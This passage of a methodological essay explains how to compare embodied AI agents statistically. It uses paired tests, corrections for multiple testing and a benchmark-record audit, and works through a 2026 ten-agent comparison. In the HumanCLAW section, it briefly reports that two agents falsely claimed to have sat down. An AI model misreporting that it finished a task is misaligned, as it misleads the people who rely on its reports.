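Simulated runs help only if the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do, which depends on how often the simulator and the robot disagree about individual tasks. If they disagree on 5 of the 40 tasks, the estimate's standard error falls from 7.7 points with the real runs alone to about 5.6. If they disagree on 11, with the same totals, the combined estimate is less certain than one from the real runs alone. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials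 on two motor policies, but they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their hedged version limits the damage from a poor simulator by dividing the 5% risk between an interval that uses the simulator and one that ignores it.

SureSim estimates one agent's success rate, and Snyder and colleagues note that such methods don't address comparisons. A tester could adapt it by running both agents in every situation and estimating B's result minus A's. The same idea should work with any substitute that is easier to run, such as running a planner on many tasks in text-only ALFWorld and on a few in the three-dimensional simulator.

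### Comparing generalisation gaps

A smaller drop in success between familiar and unseen tasks does not always mean that an agent generalises better, though some papers claim it does. The drop can be smaller simply because the agent scored lower on the familiar tasks, as happened with the VirtualHome agent with frozen weights. The ranking can also depend on whether the tester subtracts one score from the other or divides them. If agent A falls from 90% to 60% and agent B from 40% to 20%, B has the smaller drop (20 points against 30), but A keeps two-thirds of its original success while B keeps half.

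The difference between two gaps is also hard to measure, because it combines the errors of four success rates. With 300 independent episodes behind each rate and success near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points for one rate, 4.1 for the difference between two agents and 5.8 for the difference between two gaps. Detecting a 10-point difference between gaps takes about 780 episodes in each of the four sets, or over 3,100 in total, while detecting a 10-point difference between two rates takes about 780 in total.

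If one agent's score drops significantly and another's doesn't, the second isn't necessarily more robust, though people often conclude that it is. On SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues reversed an instruction to stack a green block on a yellow one and ran four motor policies 288 times each. InternVLA-M1 dropped by 9.4 points (interval 2.8 to 15.9) and X-VLA by 6.6 (interval −1.5 to 14.6). They write that the higher-scoring policies, including X-VLA, "hold" under this change. But the two drops differ by less than 3 points, with an uncertainty of about 10 points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 288 runs repeat 24 starting states 12 times each.

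For unseen tasks, the most useful comparison is usually a direct one between the two agents' success rates. Their in-distribution success rates then help explain the result.

### Choosing the winner after seeing the scores

Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 61% on average, so reporting its score as the agent's success rate would overstate it by about 11 points. With 300 tasks, the overstatement is about 4 points. Picking the best random seed or checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) inflates scores in the same way. Choosing the best checkpoint added 2.5 points on average to the LIBERO scores of the small probes that Jiang and colleagues trained.

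The remedy is to choose each agent's settings on development tasks and run the test set once. He and colleagues chose the settings of their switching program this way, but for two simulated domains they also report the best training round on the test data, and warn that those figures may be optimistic. Both agents should also get the same amount of tuning. If B's developers tried thirty prompts for B but ran A with its default prompt, part of B's lead comes from the extra attempts.

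Testing many categories creates a similar problem. If two agents are equally good at all seven ALFRED task types, a separate 5% test on each type will still find at least one difference in about 30% of studies. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each type would need p below 0.007. Comparing every pair of agents quickly increases the number of tests, since twelve agents make 66 pairs. A breakdown by task type is still worth reporting, but a surprising difference in one type calls for a new test on that type.

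Baselines copied from older papers are another source of error, even when the figures are correct, because the tester can't pair the results and the conditions may have changed. When Jiang and colleagues reran policies on SimplerEnv, some scores differed from the published ones, partly because the original papers had allowed more steps per episode. Changing the processor can also affect a run. When they ran one policy on ten LIBERO tasks with the same starting states and graphics card but a different processor, the simulator's states diverged in all ten tasks and the policy's actions in five.

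Comparing a new policy with an old result is riskier on physical robots. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues reorganised their laboratory, their shirt-folding policy stopped working. A new policy that succeeded half the time would have looked worse than the old policy's original result but better than its result when rerun. They recommend alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. For planners that call a commercial language model, alternating also protects the comparison if the provider changes the model partway through.

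### How many claimed records are provable

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues published an audit of papers that claimed a new best score on a motor-policy benchmark. The published scores alone were enough to prove the improvement significant at the 5% level for 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers report results on them, so successive records are further apart.

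A paired test needs the number of gains (episodes where only the new policy succeeds) and losses (episodes where only the old one does), but papers usually publish only averages. A LIBERO suite has 500 episodes, 50 for each of ten tasks. Suppose the old record is 90% and the new one 92%, or 450 and 460 successes. The new policy may have made 10 gains and no losses, which would be strong evidence of improvement, or 50 gains and 40 losses, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues call an improvement provably significant only if every pattern of results that fits the averages would pass their test. Starting from 90%, this takes at least 16 more successes, or 3.2 points. With fewer than three more successes, no pattern passes, and with 3 to 15 more, the averages are inconclusive. The best LIBERO scores are already above 98%, which leaves little room for provable improvements.

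The audit therefore doesn't show that 80% of LIBERO records are false. Many of them might prove significant if their developers released the result of every episode. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks require developers to release these results.

The audit is generous to the claims in two respects. It takes the previous best score from the new paper, so it misses any better result that the paper left out. Its test relies on an approximation that fails when success rates are close to 100%. The test counts a rise from 497 to 500 successes out of 500 as provably significant, although even a one-sided McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125 for three gains and no losses. It also treats the benchmark's tasks as fixed, so a provable record shows only that a policy is better at those tasks. A claim about unseen tasks would need a test that accounts for the choice of tasks.

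The same arithmetic applies to planners. On ALFRED's unseen test tasks, with only the goal as instruction, AtomTree leads FLARE by 8.6 points, or about 132 episodes. If the episodes are independent, a lead of about 55 is enough to show that AtomTree is better. LLM-Planner did better by 28 episodes with replanning, but the gain would have to be at least 33 for the averages to show that replanning helped. The episode-by-episode results of the two versions are therefore needed to tell whether it did.

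## A worked reading of a 2026 comparison of ten agents

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published Embodied Agent Arena, which compares ten vision-language agents on 1,000 cases, including 157 planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 63.7%. The three open-weight models completed between 19.1% and 31.2%. The paper's appendices give enough detail to work out what these percentages mean for household planning.

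### What the agents had to work with

The paper's charts use short names such as "Fable" and "Sol", which the appendix identifies as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol. Both have since had successors. The DeepSeek model is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. Its provider can point the same address at a newer version, so a rerun might test a different model. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before answering, also varied. Sol ran at the maximum but still came only sixth, Astra and Fable ran at high, and requests sent through an API left it unset.

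The planning tasks come from six existing benchmarks. ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, supplies 73. VirtualHome supplies 21, ALFRED and ALFWorld supply 20 each, and DiscoveryWorld, a set of small simulated scientific investigations, supplies 10. The other 13 come from HumanCLAW, where the agent steers a human body through a simulated house to find something and walk up to it or sit on it. Huang and colleagues used a fixed random seed and aimed to cover a range of abilities. They also chose how many tasks to take from each source, so text-based science experiments make up 46% of the planning score.

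In all six, the agent acts by writing Python code, and one round of code can contain several actions. For ALFRED and ALFWorld, the code can call ready-made functions for observing, searching, moving, handling objects and storing notes, so the agent must plan but doesn't have to work out each movement. Huang and colleagues report no worked examples for the planning tasks, which makes this close to a zero-shot test. However, the feedback they list includes "public progress". If an ALFRED agent learns from this that it has met one of three goal conditions, it gets a hint that a person at home wouldn't give.

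HumanCLAW allows 101 rounds of code and two million tokens per task. The other five sources allow eight rounds and 320,000 tokens. They also limit simulator steps to between 100 and 120, except VirtualHome, which allows 16. Each agent attempted each planning task once.

### Testing Astra's lead

Astra completed 126 of the 157 tasks and Gemini 4 completed 110. The Wilson intervals are 73% to 86% and 62% to 77%, which overlap slightly, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired test is more informative. The paper reports that the two agents together covered 137 tasks. Gemini 4 therefore completed 11 that Astra didn't, both completed 99, and Astra completed 27 that Gemini 4 didn't. McNemar's exact test on the 38 tasks where they differ gives

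p = 2 × [C(38, 0) + C(38, 1) + … + C(38, 11)] / 2³⁸ = 0.014.

With the same totals on two separate sets of tasks, p would have been about 0.04.

Ten agents make 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for testing all of them would require p below 0.0011. The evidence that Astra beats Gemini 4 is therefore moderate. The evidence that Astra beats Fable is much stronger, although the paper doesn't state how many tasks both completed. No two agents together completed more than 137 tasks, so Fable completed at most 11 that Astra didn't. Astra completed 26 more tasks than Fable in total, so in the least favourable case it completed 37 that Fable didn't, which gives p = 0.0002.

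Many of the tasks are also similar to one another. The 157 tasks fall into 56 families, and one family, measuring friction on a slope, has 16 tasks. The 95% interval for Astra's lead over Gemini 4 is about 3 to 18 percentage points if each task counts as independent, and about 2 to 19 if each family counts as the unit. Both intervals exclude zero, so Astra still has a lead, at least for these kinds of task.

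Each agent attempted each task only once. Two runs of Astra would also differ on some tasks, but these data don't show how many. This weakens the paper's argument that different models complement each other. Together, the ten agents solved 142 tasks, 16 more than Astra alone, but nine more attempts by Astra would probably have added some too.

### Household tasks and science tasks

The table splits the planning results by kind of source.

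| Agent | All planning (157) | ALFRED and ALFWorld (40) | VirtualHome (21) | HumanCLAW (13) | ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld (83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 126 | 29 | 20 | 3 | 74 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 110 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 13 | 20 | 1 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 6 | 17 | 3 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | 7 | 19 | 2 | 42 |
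| Qwen 3.8 Max | 58 | 5 | 19 | 2 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 49 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 30 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 30 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |

Astra and Gemini 4 each completed 52 of the 74 household tasks. Astra's 16-task lead over Gemini 4 comes entirely from the science sources, with 12 tasks from ScienceWorld and 4 from DiscoveryWorld. These results give no reason to prefer either one as a planner for a household robot.

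Huang and colleagues describe Astra's lead as "spanning sources". To check this, they removed ScienceWorld and VirtualHome and found that Astra still led on the remaining 63 tasks, by 42 to 38. But that lead comes entirely from the DiscoveryWorld tasks, without which the score is 32 to 32.

ALFRED and ALFWorld are the closest of these sources to the chores that a household planner would face. Astra completed 29 of their 40 tasks, with an interval of 57% to 84%, and Gemini 4 completed 30, with an interval of 60% to 86%. Fable, in third place, completed 13, with an interval of 20% to 48%. Even if the overlap between agents was as unfavourable as these totals allow, the paired test gives p = 0.014 for Astra against Fable and 0.008 for Gemini 4 against Fable. (The paper's text says that each open-weight model completed 4 to 8 of the 40, but its own table of results by source adds up to 4, 4 and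 5.)

In late 2026, two of the ten models completed about three-quarters of the study's household chores without worked examples, and the other eight completed a third or less. These results can't be compared directly with the 41% that AtomTree reached on ALFRED's full unseen test set, because the tasks, the ready-made functions and the budgets all differ.

Some of the gap between models may come from the Python interface. Opus 5.5 made at least one coding error in 105 of its 157 planning episodes, while Astra did so in only one. Each failure uses up one of an agent's eight rounds. Opus still completed 48 of those 105 tasks, so it might score higher with an interface it handles better.

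The choice of sources also affects how well the test separates the agents. All ten agents completed the same eight tasks, seven of them from VirtualHome, where a third of the goals involve switching something on. All ten failed another fifteen tasks, two each from ALFRED, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and nine from HumanCLAW. These 23 tasks do not affect the ranking.

Weighting the sources differently can change the leader. In planning, Astra still leads Gemini 4 by 75.2% to 65.3% when each of the six sources has equal weight, but about two-thirds of that lead then comes from DiscoveryWorld's ten tasks. In the Arena's separate robot-arm domain, Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 by 47.8% to 44.0% when every task counts equally, but Gemini 4 leads by 47.4% to 44.5% when every source counts equally.

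### Where longer tasks broke down

The ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks allow a rough check on how task length affects success. Eight of them involve placing one object, and another eight involve placing two. Astra completed seven of the one-object tasks and four of the two-object tasks, and Gemini 4 completed eight and five. The other eight agents together succeeded in 14 of 64 attempts with one object and 4 of 64 with two. The numbers are small, but all the stronger agents completed fewer tasks with two objects than with one.

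Astra failed eleven of these 40 tasks and used its full budget of eight rounds each time, so it might have completed some of them with more rounds. But a larger budget wouldn't necessarily have helped. In an ALFWorld task about cleaning a spoon, which no agent completed, Gemini 4 reached a third of the goal score by step 16 and made no further progress by step 120.

The clearest results on long tasks come from the five-goal sequences in CALVIN, the robot-arm domain, though they reflect control as well as planning. Fable, Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Astra and Opus each reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten sequences. Astra reached the third goal in seven sequences, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus in four each, Sol in one and Fable in none. A test with a single goal would therefore have rated Fable and Astra about equal.

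Across all ten agents, 60 of 100 episodes reached the first goal, 40 the second, 25 the third, 18 the fourth and 9 the fifth. Among the episodes that reached each goal, the share that went on to the next was 67%, 63%, 72% and 50%. The loss at each step looks fairly steady, but the stronger agents make up more of the later episodes, so the pooled data could hide a rising risk of failure for each agent. Only 18 episodes reached the fourth goal, which is too few to tell.

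The agents had different budgets on CALVIN. Fable had 16 rounds, and Astra, Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the three Qwen models had 20. Opus, DeepSeek and Gemini 4 had 40 rounds, twice the tokens and a new camera image every round. DeepSeek's only complete sequence took 37 rounds, so it would have failed under Astra's limit. Gemini 4 completed four sequences and Astra three, but Gemini 4 had twice as many rounds, so this is weak evidence about which is better at long sequences.

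Repairing faulty code rarely led to success. Of the 100 CALVIN episodes, 65 contained a coding error. The agent got its code running again in 62 of those, but completed all five goals in only three. Among 30 episodes with no coding error and a usable record of progress, it completed all five goals in six. Syntax errors wasted many of Fable's and Qwen 3.8 Max's rounds, but most failures came from what the robot did once the code ran.

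### Eighty attempts to sit down

All ten agents failed all eight HumanCLAW tasks that ask the agent to find a seat and sit on it. The same agents succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts at VirtualHome's sitting tasks, where the goal is symbolic and the agent doesn't have to steer a body. The agents evidently knew they had to find the seat and sit on it, but they couldn't get the body into the required position.

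Gemini 4 came close in seven of the eight tasks, getting within 20 centimetres of the seat and issuing the sit command, and Astra did so in five. Fable never found the seat. Gemini 4 made its false claim to be seated in round 44 and DeepSeek in round 70, of a possible 101, so both had plenty of rounds left to try again.

Qwen 3.5 27B made the opposite mistake. It reached a potted plant that it had to walk to but never issued the stop command, so the episode counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues describe these cases from records of single episodes and give no overall rate of false reports, so readers can't use the study to rank the agents on how reliably they recognise success.

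All ten agents scored zero, so the task may also be impossible through this interface. The simulator's check shows that the agent isn't seated, but not which condition it missed. The eight tasks are weak evidence about the agents until a person or a script has completed each one, even though they account for 63.7% of the tokens Astra used on failed planning tasks.

### Newer benchmarks, different rankings

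Two November 2026 benchmarks include Fable 5.2, the successor to the Fable model in the Arena. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 systems on tasks that require a physical result. Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score but achieved physical success on only 13 of its 60 tasks (22%, interval 13% to 34%). Agents in *WorldLeague*, too, often completed intermediate actions without reaching the goal.

*VRBench* (2026) scores plans for robot-arm tasks offline. On 50 tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 54.72 points out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 53.60 and Gemini 4 Argon 31.88. Gemini 4 matched Astra on the Arena's household tasks but scored far lower here. The gap between Fable and Astra is small compared with the variation between tasks. Eight of the nine models scored higher on single-step tasks than on composite ones. Fable averaged 59.89 on single-step tasks and 49.55 on composite ones.

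These benchmarks differ from the Arena in tasks, scoring and interfaces, and one of the models is newer, so we can't tell which difference changed the order. Ranking first on any one of them is poor evidence that a model would rank first on another set of household tasks.

### Why the scores say little about unseen tasks

All six planning sources are public benchmarks, so the ten models may have met some of the tasks in training. The newest source, HumanCLAW, dates from July 2026. The dataset card for the *HumanClawBench HSSD val41 supplement* describes 1,218 episodes in 41 indoor scenes, and researchers have to request access to the files. The agents did worst on HumanCLAW, but it also demands more body control than the other sources, so the low scores aren't evidence that exposure raised scores on the other five.

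Huang and colleagues also don't define how the planning tasks relate to anything the agents had seen. They list the tasks by type of goal, such as heating or cleaning, and don't separate familiar rooms or goal combinations from held-out ones. Only the robot-arm sources have such labels. For example, VLABench's 25 tasks include eight that are in-distribution and others with a new texture or category of object, and four of VIMA-Bench's ten are "new-task" cases. Those labels are relative to each benchmark's own demonstrations, so they mean little for a general model that didn't train on those demonstrations.

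Finally, the study doesn't vary the number of examples, so it can't show what a few demonstrations would add, or whether an agent could apply a demonstrated skill to a different task. The paper's appendix gives one hint from motor control. An agent picked up a towel in none of three attempts without demonstrations, and in two of three after receiving a video of a person doing it, but three attempts are too few to rule out chance. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) has a more useful design for robot-arm tasks. It compares runs under the normal step limit with runs allowed up to ten times as many steps, and adds an in-context learning condition. Applied to the Arena's household tasks, the same design would show whether Astra's eleven failures came from a shortage of steps, a shortage of examples or neither.

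*Harness VLA* (2026) tests a language-model agent that directs a learned motor policy with fixed weights, and it separates seen from unseen composite tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, success was 61.3% on seen composites and 13.8% on unseen ones. With GPT-6 Astra, it was 43.75% and 42.5%. A single average over both sets would have hidden that the newer model did worse on the seen tasks but about three times as well on the unseen ones.
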